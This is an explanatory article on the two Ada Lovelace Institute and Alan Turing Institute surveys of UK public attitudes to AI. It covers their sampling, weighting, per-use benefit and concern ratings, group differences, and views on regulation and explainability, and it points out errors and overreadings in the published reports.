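# "How do people feel about AI?": the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute surveys of UK public attitudes

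## What the surveys are and how they were carried out

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute have run two surveys of public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) in the United Kingdom, both titled *How do people feel about AI?* Wave one covered 4,010 adults in Great Britain in November and December 2022 and came out in June 2023. Wave two covered 3,513 adults across the whole United Kingdom in October and November 2024 and came out in March 2025. Both included questions about particular uses of AI, such as assessing the risk of cancer from a scan or recognising faces for the police, and both drew respondents from pools that survey firms had recruited at random.

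The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 as a research body to make data and AI "work for people and society". The institute also argues publicly for stronger regulation of AI, so it has a position on a subject its surveys cover. The Alan Turing Institute, founded in 2015, is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. A team from both institutes wrote the wave-one report with substantial help from survey methodologists at the London School of Economics. The Turing and the Arts and Humanities Research Council funded wave one. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Tvesha Sippy of the Turing wrote the wave-two report, with Octavia Field Reid and Helen Margetts. Wave two was part of Public Voices in AI, a project funded by Responsible AI UK and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council.

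Two reports share the title *How do people feel about AI?*. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's report covers wave one, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's report covers wave two. The wave-two report labels the surveys "2022/23" and "2024/25". All interviews for the second survey took place in 2024, although Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), who reanalyse it in *BSA 42*, call it the 2025 survey.

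### Asking about uses instead of "AI"

Most earlier surveys asked people about AI in general, or about a single application. In the October 2025 slides *How do people feel about AI?*, Modhvadia sums up the older approach as a single line from "helpful" to "harmful". But few respondents can say what the term "AI" covers. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute cite a 2022 government tracker survey in which 13% of people said they could fully explain AI, and a 2017 Royal Society survey in which 10% did. If one respondent is thinking of a phone and another of an armed drone, averaging their answers doesn't show what people think of either technology.

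The institutes described each use of AI in a few sentences before asking about it. Respondents said whether they had heard of it, then how beneficial they thought it would be (very, fairly, not very or not at all), and then how concerned they were, on a similar four-point scale. They then picked specific benefits and concerns from a list. Because the two ratings were separate, people could call a technology both very useful and very worrying, and many did. The net benefit score in both reports is the benefit rating minus the concern rating.

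The descriptions respondents read matter a good deal under this design. For example, the wave-one description of AI for assessing welfare eligibility began by saying that some organisations use AI to help decide who qualifies for a programme, and that the system draws on past decisions to assess a new applicant. It then named Universal Credit, Jobseeker's Allowance and Disability Living Allowance, and said that the technology learns patterns from earlier applicants' data, including their employment history and disability status. The last sentence told respondents that, in many cases, an application is considered only after the computer has judged it eligible.

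That is a reasonable account of such a system, but it could easily push answers towards concern. The computer stands between the applicant and any human official, and the text mentions no appeal or error rate. In the description of cancer screening, the technology gives a prediction to a doctor, and the description of robotic care assistants includes a human carer on call. Some of the gap between the ratings for cancer and for welfare may therefore come from the different roles the descriptions gave to humans. The effect could be especially large for welfare, because only 19% of wave-one respondents had heard of this use, so the description was probably nearly all that most of the others had to go on. Measuring the effect would require giving different versions of the description to random halves of the sample. Until that is done, it is safest to cite each result as a reaction to the use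 as described.

### Wave one: 17 uses, nine per person

Kantar, a market research company, carried out the first survey on its Public Voice panel, a standing pool of survey participants recruited by random selection (a "random probability panel"). People cannot sign themselves up, which keeps out enthusiasts and those who answer surveys to earn money. The panel had 24,673 active adult members in Great Britain at the time. Kantar sorted them by sex, age, education and region, and drew a random sample from the sorted list.

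Of the 4,010 respondents, 3,757 answered online. Interviewers telephoned another 252 people who did not use the internet or preferred to talk. (The table of respondents at the back of the report lists 253, which matches the total.) The institutes accept that they may still have missed the people most cut off from digital technology and those with little free time.

The questionnaire covered 17 uses of AI, from robotic vacuum cleaners and targeted advertising to job screening and autonomous weapons. To keep the average interview to 20 minutes, each person answered questions about roughly nine of them. Everyone was asked about facial recognition for unlocking a phone. The other 16 uses were split between respondents. For example, one person was asked about border control and another about police surveillance, or one about welfare eligibility and another about job eligibility. Between 1,974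 and 2,036 people rated each of these 16 uses. The base for a wave-one figure on driverless cars, for instance, is therefore about 2,000, not the 4,010 in the report's headline. Nobody rated both driverless cars and autonomous weapons, so comparing the two means comparing different people's answers. The full sample answered the three general questions on governance, regulation and explainability.

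OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after fieldwork for wave one began. Some respondents must have answered after the release, but the heavy media coverage came later, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute present the results as a picture of opinion before that surge of interest. None of the 17 uses of AI in the survey was a general-purpose chatbot. Wave one is therefore a poor guide to what people think now, though it is useful as a baseline.

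### Wave two: eight uses, asked of everyone

For the second survey, the institutes switched to the Opinion Panel run by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), an independent non-profit. NatCen recruits panel members from people who have just taken part in one of its random-sample surveys, mainly the British Social Attitudes survey, and has recruited members in Northern Ireland through separate surveys there. Between 25 October and 24 November 2024, 3,513 of the 5,650 invited panel members took part, 3,291 online and 222 by telephone. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* and the institutes' report give the same fieldwork figures. The sample included 156 people in Northern Ireland, which the first survey had left out.

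That is a response rate of 62%, counting only people who were already on the panel. NatCen's *Society Watch Technical Information* (2025), which documents a later survey on the same panel, notes that such rates leave out everyone who refused the recruitment survey, declined to join the panel or dropped out. The British Social Attitudes survey got answers from about 11% of eligible individuals in both 2023 and 2024. For people recruited through a round like that, the overall response rate would be about 7% (62% of 11%), before accounting for those who took the first survey but declined to join the panel. NatCen argues that its weighting deals with much of the resulting bias and that the panel rate is the better guide to the risk that remains. It may well be right, though weighting can correct only for characteristics that NatCen has measured. If people who distrust institutions also avoid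 surveys, adjusting for age and income will not fully correct for their absence.

In the second wave, every respondent answered about every use, which meant a shorter list of eight. Six were also in the first wave: facial recognition in policing, welfare eligibility, cancer risk, loan repayment risk, robotic care assistants and driverless cars. The two new ones were mental health chatbots and general-purpose large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Job screening, political advertising and autonomous weapons were among the uses dropped, so the surveys can't be used to track how opinion of those has changed since 2022. NatCen's summary of benefits and risks lists seven of the eight technologies, omitting LLMs.

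### Who the second survey set out to reach

The institutes dropped the split questionnaire partly because it left too few respondents from small groups answering each question. Wave one had 90 Black respondents, and because most questions went to half the sample, only about 45 of them would have rated any given use of AI. The institutes did not report any differences between ethnic groups because the samples were too small to support them. Modhvadia describes voices "getting lost within a nationally representative framing", which the split design made worse.

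In wave two, the institutes oversampled people on low incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian people, meaning that they deliberately surveyed more of them than their share of the population would give. They reasoned that AI may affect these groups differently and that surveys often miss them. Low income meant a household income of £1,500 a month or less after adjusting for household size. The final sample had 1,319 people on low incomes, 962 with low digital skills, 433 Asian or Asian British people and 198 Black or Black British people, and many respondents fell into more than one group.

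The target for each ethnic group was 380 respondents. The Ada Lovelace Institute had compared nine survey providers and picked the one best able to reach enough people from minority backgrounds with sound random sampling, but its panel had only 353 Black members, too few to meet the target even if everyone responded. NatCen invited all of them and 198 answered, a rate of 56%. Small numbers are also why the categories are broad. "Asian" includes people of Bangladeshi, Pakistani and Chinese background, and the survey cannot reliably separate them.

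The team also had difficulty sampling digitally excluded people, because the panel records did not show who lacked digital skills. It instead selected members using a rough measure of how often they used the internet. The survey then tested skills properly, but only among the people selected this way. The institute thinks the sample still has too few people with low digital skills.

### What differs between the waves

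| | Wave one | Wave two |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Great Britain | United Kingdom, including Northern Ireland |
| Panel | Kantar Public Voice | NatCen Opinion Panel |
| Respondents | 4,010 | 3,513 |
| Definition of AI | Computers doing complex tasks "commonly thought to require intelligence" | Tasks "commonly thought to require human reasoning and logic"; adds that AI can generate text, images, music or video |
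| Uses of AI | 17 | 8 (6 repeated, 2 new) |
| Routing | Each person asked about 9 uses | Everyone asked about all 8 |
| Sample design | Random sample from the panel, no boosted groups | Random sample with extra low-income, digitally excluded, Black and Asian people |

A shift of a few points between 2022 and 2024 could have several causes besides a change of opinion, because the changes in the table were made together and the two waves questioned different people. No single change rules out a comparison over time. Northern Ireland has under 3% of the UK population, and weighting corrects for the boosted groups in the national figures. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes its comparisons as indicative of trends and not conclusive evidence of change.

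### Weighting and margins of error

Both surveys count some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population more closely. In wave one, 283 respondents had no qualifications, and weighting made them count as 443, about 1.6 each. The 1,562 graduates counted as 1,407. In wave two, the weights also had to correct for the oversampling. Otherwise low-income respondents, who made up 38% of the sample, would have skewed the national figures towards their own views.

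The margin of error is the range around a survey percentage within which the population's true figure probably lies, by convention with 95% confidence. For a simple random sample of n people and a proportion p, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is widest when p is 50%. At 50%, the margin is just under 2 percentage points either way for all 3,513 people in wave two, and slightly over 2 for the roughly 2,000 people who rated a typical use in wave one. It is 7 points for the 198 Black respondents and 11 for the 73 respondents aged 18 to 24.

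Weighting widens these ranges, because a sample is less precise when a few people count heavily. NatCen's *Technical details* (2025) reports that the variance in the 2024 British Social Attitudes survey was 60% higher than under simple random sampling, so its 4,120 respondents gave the precision of a simple random sample of 2,568. An increase of that size multiplies every margin of error by about 1.26. If it applied to wave two of the AI survey, a margin of 7 points would become 9, and one of 11 would become more than 14. The true factor for the AI survey could be higher or lower, and it will vary from group to group.

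Some findings clearly hold even with the wider margin of error. In wave two, 57% of Black respondents were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public. With that margin, the figure for Black people would lie between 48% and 66%.

Claims about the youngest adults are much less reliable. In wave one, 341 people aged 18 to 24 took part, and they made up 10% of the weighted sample. In wave two they were 2% of respondents before weighting, so each of the 73 would have to count about five times to reach a similar share. A reported figure of 40% for this age group is compatible with a true figure anywhere from 29% to 51%, and weighting widens that range. The report's broader band of 18 to 44 is a better choice for citing wave two on "young people".

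The institutes have put the raw data, tables and codebooks for both waves online. Data Resources Training Network's *Attitudes to AI*, a short guide to the files, tells users to apply the weights in every analysis. As of December 2026, the institutes have not published a third wave. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports a late-2025 poll of 1,928 UK adults that dealt only with regulation and did not repeat the questions on each use of AI, though it can be mistaken for a third wave.

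## How to read the results for each use of AI

### Awareness and experience

In wave two, 93% of people had heard of driverless cars and 90% had heard of facial recognition in policing. Only 18% had heard of AI for assessing welfare eligibility, almost the same as the 19% in wave one. Awareness was also low for robotic care assistants (24%), the assessment of loan repayment risk (24%) and mental health chatbots (25%). People know about the uses that make the news, but an applicant has little way of telling whether software helped to decide a benefit claim or a mortgage. Low awareness therefore doesn't mean these systems are rare, and the Ada Lovelace Institute lists welfare, loan and cancer assessment among the uses already in operation. Most of the ratings below for welfare and loan assessment are first impressions.

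LLMs had quickly become familiar by late 2024, when 61% of respondents had heard of them and 40% had used one for at least one of the tasks on the institutes' list. A third had used them to search for answers, 21% for education, 21% for everyday tasks such as writing emails, and 8% for guidance on matters like tax or legal disputes. These figures are no longer current. By March 2026, 72% of UK adults had used an AI chatbot, according to a King's College London survey.

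Seven per cent of respondents had some experience of a mental health chatbot. The Ada Lovelace Institute's wave-two report equates this with about two million people, citing a UK population of 68.3 million, but 7% of 68.3 million is 4.8 million. The survey covered only adults, roughly 54 million people, so the correct figure is a little under four million. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* gives a far higher share, but for a broader question.

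In wave one, 35% of people had heard of AI for assessing loan repayment risk and 32% had heard of robotic care assistants. Two years later, both figures were 24%. The institute says only that awareness of risk and eligibility technologies has not significantly increased. But people don't often forget having heard of a technology, and the 11-point fall for loan repayment risk is several times what sampling error would produce. Something about the panel or the questions probably changed the answers.

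### Benefit and concern

The table combines "very" and "fairly" beneficial responses, and does the same for concern. Where the reports give a value only in a chart, the table shows either whether the value is above or below 50%, or a dash.

| Use of AI | Beneficial, wave one | Beneficial, wave two | Concerned, wave one | Concerned, wave two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer risk from a scan | 88% | 86% | 50% or less | – |
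| Facial recognition in policing | 86% | 91% | 50% or less | 39% |
| Loan repayment risk | Over 50% | – | 50% or less | – |
| Robotic care assistants | Over 50% | 55% | 50% or less | 58% |
| Welfare eligibility | 50% or less | 47% | 44% | 59% |
| Driverless cars | 50% or less | 45% | 72% | 75% |
| General-purpose LLMs | Not asked | 63% | Not asked | 47% |
| Mental health chatbots | Not asked | 36% | Not asked | 63% |

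People could rate the same use of AI as both beneficial and concerning. In wave two, 55% thought robotic care assistants would be beneficial and 58% were concerned about them, so at least 13% said both. The clearest case is cancer screening, which 88% called beneficial in wave one, although 56% worried that doctors would rely on it too heavily. Quoting only one of those figures can make the public seem either delighted or alarmed.

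### The net benefit score

To work out the score, the institutes coded both answers from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("very"). Someone who finds a use very beneficial (3) and is somewhat concerned about it (2) scores 3 − 2, or +1. Scores run from −3 to +3, and the published figure is the average. (The appendix to the Ada Lovelace Institute's wave-one report describes the subtraction the wrong way round, but its results follow the usual definition.)

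An average score near zero can come from very different sets of answers. If 100 people all say that a technology is fairly beneficial and that they are somewhat concerned, each scores 2 − 2, and the mean is zero. The mean is also zero if all 100 answer "not at all" to both questions because they don't care, or if 50 think the technology is very beneficial and have no concerns while the other 50 see no benefit and are very concerned. A government could deploy the technology quietly in the second case but would face serious opposition in the third, so a score near zero needs to be read alongside the full distribution of answers.

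In wave two, cancer risk assessment had a net score of 1.34, down from 1.58 in wave one, and facial recognition in policing scored 1.17, down from 1.23. A fall of 0.24 equals the effect of about one person in four moving one step on one of the two questions. A larger share of people called police facial recognition beneficial (91% against 86%), but cancer risk assessment had the higher net score. LLMs scored 0.38, robotic care assistants −0.07 and mental health chatbots −0.56.

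The score also leaves out anyone who answered "don't know" to either question, and that group is large for some uses. In Sippy and colleagues' published counts for about 2,150 respondents, some 95% had a score for police facial recognition, but only 77% had one for LLMs or for mental health chatbots. The 0.38 for LLMs is therefore the average among people who gave an opinion on both questions, while the 63% who called LLMs beneficial is a share of all respondents.

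The wave-two report contradicts itself about a score close to zero. Its summary says that benefits outweighed concerns for five of the six repeated uses in wave one but only three in wave two, which can be true only if welfare eligibility had a positive score in wave one. Later, the report says that score was negative. The Ada Lovelace Institute's wave-one report gives the score as 0.04 and describes it as evenly balanced.

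The drop from five to three depends on welfare starting just above zero (0.04) and care assistants ending just below it (−0.07). If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5, which is a reasonable assumption on this scale, the margin of error on each average is about 0.07 or more, so neither score is clearly different from zero. It is better to cite the scores for each use than the count.

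### What people expect to go right and wrong

Respondents could select as many of the listed benefits and concerns as they liked. Speed was often among the benefits they chose. In wave two, 85% expected earlier detection of cancer and 52% expected faster decisions on welfare. The concerns varied more between uses. 82% thought patients looked after by care robots would miss out on human contact, and 66% thought LLM users would lose problem-solving or critical thinking skills. In welfare, 60% feared that officers would rely too heavily on the system, and the same share feared that it would be worse than an officer at taking account of individual circumstances.

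Selecting a concern from a list is weaker evidence of worry than a rating, because the list suggests concerns to people. Only 39% said they were concerned about facial recognition in policing, but 57% selected overreliance and 54% selected false accusations. Many of them must have seen a possible problem without being much bothered by it. The 54% is the share who selected false accusations as a concern, so citing it as the share worried about police facial recognition is wrong.

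The answers on discrimination contradict much of the commentary on AI. For loans, 44% thought AI would be less likely than bank staff to discriminate, and 16% thought it would be more likely. For welfare, the figures were 39% and 14%. The public seems to have either a fairly low opinion of human fairness in these decisions or a fairly high opinion of software's.

For policing, the equivalent figures are probably 46% and 15%, but the appendix table of benefits in the Ada Lovelace Institute's wave-two report shows 66% for the first. The table is missing a row, "more accurate than the police", which appears in the list that Sippy and colleagues print. The percentages are still in their original order, so every one after the first is beside the wrong label. The main text of the report gives 66% for accuracy and 51% for saving money, which confirms the shift. Before quoting a figure like this,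 readers can check it against the raw data or the findings website, both linked in the Data Resources Training Network's guide.

Worry about personal data was much more common in wave two. The share concerned that police facial recognition would gather personal information that could reach third parties rose from 38% to 56%. For welfare, the share who thought personal information would be less safe rose from 19% to 33%. In a separate question, 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing data about them with private companies to train AI. That question mentioned no benefit, so the answers don't show how people would weigh the risk against, say, better cancer screening.

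### Has concern risen since 2022?

The main change between the two waves was that concern grew, while views of the benefits held steady. The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release for wave two, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), says concern increased for all six uses of AI included in both waves, but NatCen says it increased for five, with driverless cars as the exception.

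The disagreement may come from how the margin of error is calculated. Concern about driverless cars rose from 72% to 75%. For simple random samples, the margin of error on that difference is about 2.4 points, so the 3-point rise is just outside it. If weighting widens the margin by the factor of 1.26 used above, it becomes 3.1 points, and the rise is just inside it. The results are best read as showing that concern about driverless cars was high in both waves and may have risen slightly.

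The rise in concern about welfare eligibility, by contrast, is too large to be explained by chance in drawing the samples. Concern went from 44% to 59%, and the margin of error on that 15-point gap is about 3.4 points, even after the same allowance for weighting.

The remaining possible explanation is that the institutes changed how they ran the survey. Northern Ireland's population is too small for its inclusion to explain a gap of this size, and the weighting corrects for the oversampling of some groups.

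The new panel and questionnaire are harder to rule out as a cause of the differences between waves. The fall in awareness of loan assessment suggests that they can move a result by about ten points. The tick-box answers also suggest that wave-two respondents were readier to tick boxes in general. For welfare, adding up the percentages gives the average number of boxes ticked per person. Concerns rose from about 3.5 to 4.2, but benefits also rose, from about 1.9 to 2.1, although the lists were the same length in both waves. For police facial recognition, more people ticked that personal information would be less safe (21% to 37%), but more also ticked that it would be safer (11% to 23%, after correcting the shifted rows).

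There is still a decent argument that much of the rise in concern is real. If the new panel were gloomier about technology, its ratings of benefit should have fallen too, and they didn't. If it were more inclined to agree with survey questions in general, ratings of benefit should have risen along with concern. They did rise by five points for police facial recognition, but the Ada Lovelace Institute found no comparable increase elsewhere. To produce the whole pattern artificially, a change in the survey would have to raise concern without affecting ratings of benefit. A new description of the welfare system could do that, for instance, but this is a narrower explanation.

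Other polling mildly supports this. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that the share of UK adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026.

The press release omits the institute's caution that comparisons between the waves are only indicative, and a slide in Modhvadia's later presentation for the Ada Lovelace Institute says without qualification that "concern is rising". A careful citation would say that 59% were concerned about AI in welfare decisions in late 2024, compared with 44% in a similar but not identical survey two years earlier.

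### Differences between groups

Black and Asian respondents were more concerned than the public about police facial recognition (57% and 52%, against 39%). Black respondents were also more concerned about the use of AI to assess welfare eligibility (71% against 59%). These groups' concern is strongest where the state is judging people, and does not extend to AI in general. In both groups, 80% thought LLMs would be beneficial, compared with 63% of the public, and Asian respondents were less concerned than average about robotic care assistants (49% against 58%).

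The Ada Lovelace Institute's wave-two report gives two sets of figures for the share of people who fear false accusations by police systems. The summary gives 66% for Black people and 62% for Asian people, while the main text gives 62% and 61%. The main text also gives 66% as the share of Black people worried about overreliance, so that number may be in the summary by mistake. In both sets, the figures for both groups are higher than the 54% for the public.

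In comparisons like these, people on low incomes may also be older or have fewer digital skills, and any of the three could explain a difference in attitudes. To separate them, a regression model for each use of AI estimates how much the net benefit score changes with one characteristic among people who are the same on every other characteristic in the model. The model includes age, sex, education, income, ethnicity, digital skills, awareness of the technology and two general attitudes to technological change.

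People with low incomes still had lower scores for most uses. Sippy and colleagues ran a second regression on the same data, with political views among the controls, and found the income difference for all eight uses. It was largest for welfare, where people with household incomes above £1,500 a month scored 0.35 higher than those below, a modest gap on a scale from −3 to +3. The institute suggests that worries about fairness, access and bias could be the cause, which is plausible, but the regression doesn't test it.

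According to both Sippy and colleagues and the slides, people on low incomes are more concerned about every use in the survey. But the wave-two report shows less concern about LLMs among people on low incomes (42%) than among the public (47%). It is safer to cite the finding that people on low incomes see less net benefit.

The ethnic differences are less robust under regression. The institute found that Black respondents' lower net scores were no longer statistically significant once it controlled for the other factors. In the model by Sippy and colleagues, however, Black respondents did score significantly lower on police facial recognition, by 0.36, and Asian respondents by 0.39. The estimate for Black respondents is much less certain because there were fewer of them. Its 95% range runs from about −0.67 to −0.05, so a slightly different set of controls could easily make it non-significant.

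The institute's controls also include whether people think technology makes society better or worse. That is close to what the net benefit score measures, so holding it constant may remove part of a real difference between groups. A "not significant" result here leaves open whether the groups differ. For a police force deciding whether to deploy facial recognition, the unadjusted 57% is more useful, because the Black residents the force deals with won't be matched to everyone else on income and education.

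People with few digital skills were less likely than the public as a whole to think LLMs would be beneficial (41% against 63%), but they were also less likely to be concerned (38% against 47%). This suggests that many of them had no view at all.

In both regressions, graduates are more positive than other people about driverless cars and robotic care assistants. The institute found them less positive about most other uses, but Sippy and colleagues found a significant negative difference only for police facial recognition.

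None of these characteristics predicts an individual's view well. Together, all the factors in the model by Sippy and colleagues, including politics, account for 16% of the variation in scores for police facial recognition and 1% for mental health chatbots. Most of the disagreement about AI is between people of the same age, income, education and ethnicity.

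## How to read the answers on regulation, explanations and trust

Most of the answers on governance are about AI in general, unlike the ratings of particular uses, which makes them easy to quote and to overinterpret.

### Laws and appeals

In both waves, people could tick as many items as they liked from a list of things that "would make you more comfortable with AI technologies being used". The share who ticked laws and regulations that prohibit some uses of technology and guide the use of all AI rose from 62% in wave one to 72% in wave two. The share who ticked clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision rose from 59% to 65%.

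So most people think they would feel better about AI if the law covered it. The answers don't show how much better, or what people would give up for it, because none of the options came with a drawback. The option on laws also combines a ban on some uses with rules for all of them, so someone who only wants autonomous weapons outlawed would choose the same option as someone who wants every chatbot licensed. And the option doesn't specify new laws, so a respondent could have had existing data protection rules in mind.

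The headline of the first press release, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Majority of British public support 'laws and regulations'* (2023), turned the 62% into "support", though the body text describes the question correctly. NatCen does the same with the 72%. This isn't a wild reading, since few people would oppose something that made them more comfortable. But it invites readers to treat the other 28% as opponents, and many of them probably aren't. Someone already relaxed about AI has no reason to tick the box, and neither does someone whom no law could reassure. The headline of the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 press release, that laws "would increase their comfort", is the version to copy. (The same release dates the 62% to 2023, but people gave those answers in 2022.)

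Support for regulating AI or slowing its pace is lower when the question mentions a downside. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), a UK poll from a US technology think tank, found that 56% thought policymakers should move cautiously before making new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. On the pace of AI, 43% preferred to proceed responsibly at the expense of speed and 39% preferred to move fast and stay at the frontier. The question about laws leans against regulation because it mentions a risk of legislating but none of waiting. Someone could easily agree with it and also tick "laws and regulations" in the institutes' survey.

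The rise from 62% to 72% is far too large to be sampling error, but much of it may be because wave-two respondents were more willing to tick boxes. On the welfare lists, selections rose by about 10% for benefits and 20% for concerns. Similar increases here would take laws from 62% to between 68% and 74%, and appeals from 59% to between 65% and 71%. Both actual results fall in those ranges. Demand for laws may well have grown along with concern about AI, but the rise from 62% to 72% is weak evidence for it.

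An option that got no headline gives better evidence of a change of opinion. In wave one, assurance that a government regulator had found the AI acceptable was the least popular of the seven items, at 38%. In wave two, Sippy and colleagues found that 58% of left-wing respondents and 55% of right-wing ones ticked it. Respondents ticking more boxes overall would not alone explain so large a rise. In a later poll for the Ada Lovelace Institute, 89% backed an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*.

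Wave two also had an eighth item, information on how an AI system reached a decision "about you", which 61% ticked. Wave one had only a general option on explanations, which 54% ticked, so the two figures don't show a trend.

### Who should keep AI safe

In wave one, people could choose up to two of seven options when asked who "should be most responsible for ensuring AI is used safely". An independent regulator came first with 41%, ahead of the companies developing AI with 26%. In wave two, regulators and companies each got 58%.

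The 17-point difference isn't good evidence of a swing towards regulators, because wave two seems to have allowed people more than two choices. With two choices each, the percentages can't add up to more than 200, and in wave one they came to 171. In wave two, regulators and companies account for 116. The Ada Lovelace Institute's breakdown by nation implies about 35% for international standards bodies and 30% for an oversight committee with citizen involvement, which brings the total to around 181. The remaining options (scientists, the government and the organisations that use AI) drew 57 points in wave one and would have had to fall below 20 to keep the wave two total under 200, but in Wales 37% chose scientists.

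The institutes almost certainly lifted the limit on how many answers people could choose in wave two. If so, companies may have caught up simply because they were a popular third choice. The questionnaire is online and worth checking before comparing the two waves.

In the wave-two survey, 58% of people said a regulator should be responsible and 58% said AI companies should be. The report's summary says 58% believe "both" should be responsible, which sounds as though 58% chose the pair. These are separate results, so the share who chose both could be anywhere from 16% to 58%.

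Age makes a large difference. In wave one, 43% of people aged 18 to 24 chose the companies and 25% chose a regulator. Among those aged 65 to 74, 52% chose a regulator. Only 17% of people over 55 chose the companies. Similarly, in wave two, people aged 18 to 44 preferred companies and those over 55 preferred regulators.

The survey question doesn't support NatCen's description of the younger group as leaning towards "company-led oversight". Young people could say companies should be responsible for safety because they trust companies to police themselves or because they want developers to answer for the damage they cause, and neither wave asked people what they meant by "responsible". The Ada Lovelace Institute's wave-one report suggests something close to the second reason, noting that young people also report the most exposure to online harms.

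In Northern Ireland, 48% chose the oversight committee, compared with 30% in England. The Northern Irish sample had 156 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points before weighting and perhaps 10 after, so the gap is probably real. The institute did not test the gap, and it is best treated as something to check in a larger Northern Irish survey.

### Explanations and accuracy

Before the question about explainability, respondents in both waves were told that many AI systems aim to make decisions faster and more accurately than a human can, but that it may not always be possible to explain a decision to the person affected. They then picked one of four statements.

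| Statement (shortened) | Wave one | Wave two |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy matters more than giving an explanation | 10% | 8% |
| Sometimes explain, even if the decision is less accurate | 26% | 30%, including don't know |
| Always explain, even if all AI decisions are less accurate | 22% | 25% |
| Humans should always decide, and be able to explain | 31% | 37% |
| Don't know or prefer not to say | 11% | Included above |

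According to the wave-two report, 62% of respondents think an explanation should always accompany a decision. That figure must include the 37% who want humans to decide, because respondents could pick only one statement, and 62%, 37% and 8% add up to more than 100%. So only about 25% want AI to make the decision and always explain it.

The same two rows add up to 53% in wave one. The Ada Lovelace Institute reads the two waves as showing little change, but the rise from 53% to 62% is nearly as big as the rise for laws, which it presents as growing demand. It should treat both rises as notable or neither. NatCen's summary of wave two makes the comparison more confusing by giving the wave-one figure, 31%, for humans deciding.

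The question probably does not measure a trade-off. Only the first three statements are about how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. People who choose the fourth reject the premise that a computer should decide, and the statement mentions no loss of accuracy in return. It also combines a wish for a human to decide with a wish for explanations, so someone who wants a human to decide because a human can be held to account, or can show mercy, has to pick a statement about explanations as well.

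Among wave-one respondents who were willing to consider the trade-off and picked one of the first three options, 45% said "sometimes", 38% said "always" and 17% put accuracy first. In wave two, "always" may have overtaken "sometimes", because only about 19% chose "sometimes" if the share answering "don't know" stayed the same.

In wave one, people under 45 most often chose "sometimes", while older people most often wanted humans to decide. In wave two, "sometimes" was the most common answer only among those aged 18 to 34.

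The question also doesn't specify what the decision is about or how much accuracy would be lost. Giving up one correct diagnosis in a thousand for an explanation is very different from giving up one in ten. Citizens' juries, where members of the public hear evidence and discuss it, gave different answers for different settings. According to WiredGov's *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*, jurors wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice so that they could challenge a decision or check that it was fair. In healthcare, they preferred to know that the decision was accurate. The UK's data protection regulator published the research, and the first key finding in ICO (2019) is that the importance of explanations depends on context. The juries were far smaller than the surveys and can't supply national percentages, but their question was better because it specified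 the setting. The 62% figure is not evidence that patients would accept a less accurate scan.

In answer to a separate wave-two question, 63% said they were uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives, as did 68% of people on low incomes and 69% of those with few digital skills. This is compatible with 86% calling AI cancer screening beneficial, because the survey described a system that advises a doctor, and people seem much happier with AI informing decisions than making them.

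### Companies, data and the power to stop

Wave one respondents said how concerned they would be if different kinds of outside organisation built two tools, one for the Department for Work and Pensions to assess welfare claims and one for hospitals to predict cancer risk. For the welfare tool, 66% were concerned about private companies, 51% about another government body, 46% about not-for-profit organisations and 42% about universities. For the cancer tool, 61% were concerned about private companies and 44% about a government body.

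These levels are high partly because asking about each builder in turn prompts people to worry. In the same survey, only 44% were concerned about using AI to assess welfare eligibility, barely more than the 42% who were concerned about academics building the tool. The gap between builders is more informative than any single figure. Concern was 24 points higher when a company built the same tool than when academics did, which is good evidence that people distrust commercial developers in public services.

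In wave two, 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing data with private companies to train AI. This result is harder to interpret because people may object to the companies, to the training or to any sharing of their data, and one question can't separate the three. The Ada Lovelace Institute connects the result to proposals for sharing anonymised NHS data, but the report describes the question as being about "data about them". Some of the 83% would presumably worry less if nobody could identify them.

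Wave two also asked how important it was for the government or independent regulators, and not just private companies, to have the power to stop the use of a harmful product, monitor risks, set safety standards and get safety information from developers. The power to stop the use of a harmful product was important to 88% of respondents. This figure is better evidence than the 72% that the public wants enforceable rules, because the question specified a power and who should hold it.

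The 88% figure has its own weakness, because the question assumes the product is harmful, and it's hard to argue that a regulator should have to leave a harmful product on sale. The real disputes are over who decides that a product is harmful, and on what evidence. The report also describes the power in two ways. In the list of powers, a regulator could act if a product "causes harm", but the text beside the 88% refers to a product deemed to pose a "risk of serious harm". Only the second version would let a regulator act before any harm occurs, so the figure's relevance to an argument about precaution depends on which version respondents saw.

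Half of respondents (50%) did not feel that their views and values were represented in current decisions about AI and how it affects their lives, while 27% did. This figure is hard to interpret because the survey didn't cover decisions in other areas, such as housing or energy, where people might feel just as unrepresented. Feeling unrepresented was more common among people aged 65 to 74 (57%) than among those aged 18 to 24 (40%), although the figure for the younger group comes from only 73 people.

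### Harms that "may have been" AI-generated

The statistic most likely to mislead is that 67% of the public have experienced AI-generated harms, because the survey asked about online harms that may have been AI-generated. It covered fraud or scams, deepfake images or videos, false information, and content that promotes violence, abuse or hate. The 67% are people who had come across at least one of these a few times or more. False information was the most common (61%), followed by fraud and deepfakes (58% each) and violent or hateful content (39%).

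For each of the four, at least 20% of people were unsure whether AI had produced what they saw. The others could easily be wrong, since a scam email written by a person looks much like one written by a chatbot. Deepfakes are made with AI by definition, but people can report only the ones they spotted.

The word "experienced" also sounds stronger than what the survey measured, which is how often people think they run into such material. Someone who deleted an obvious scam and someone who lost their savings to one could both count towards the 58% for fraud, so the survey's figures can't be used to estimate victims or losses.

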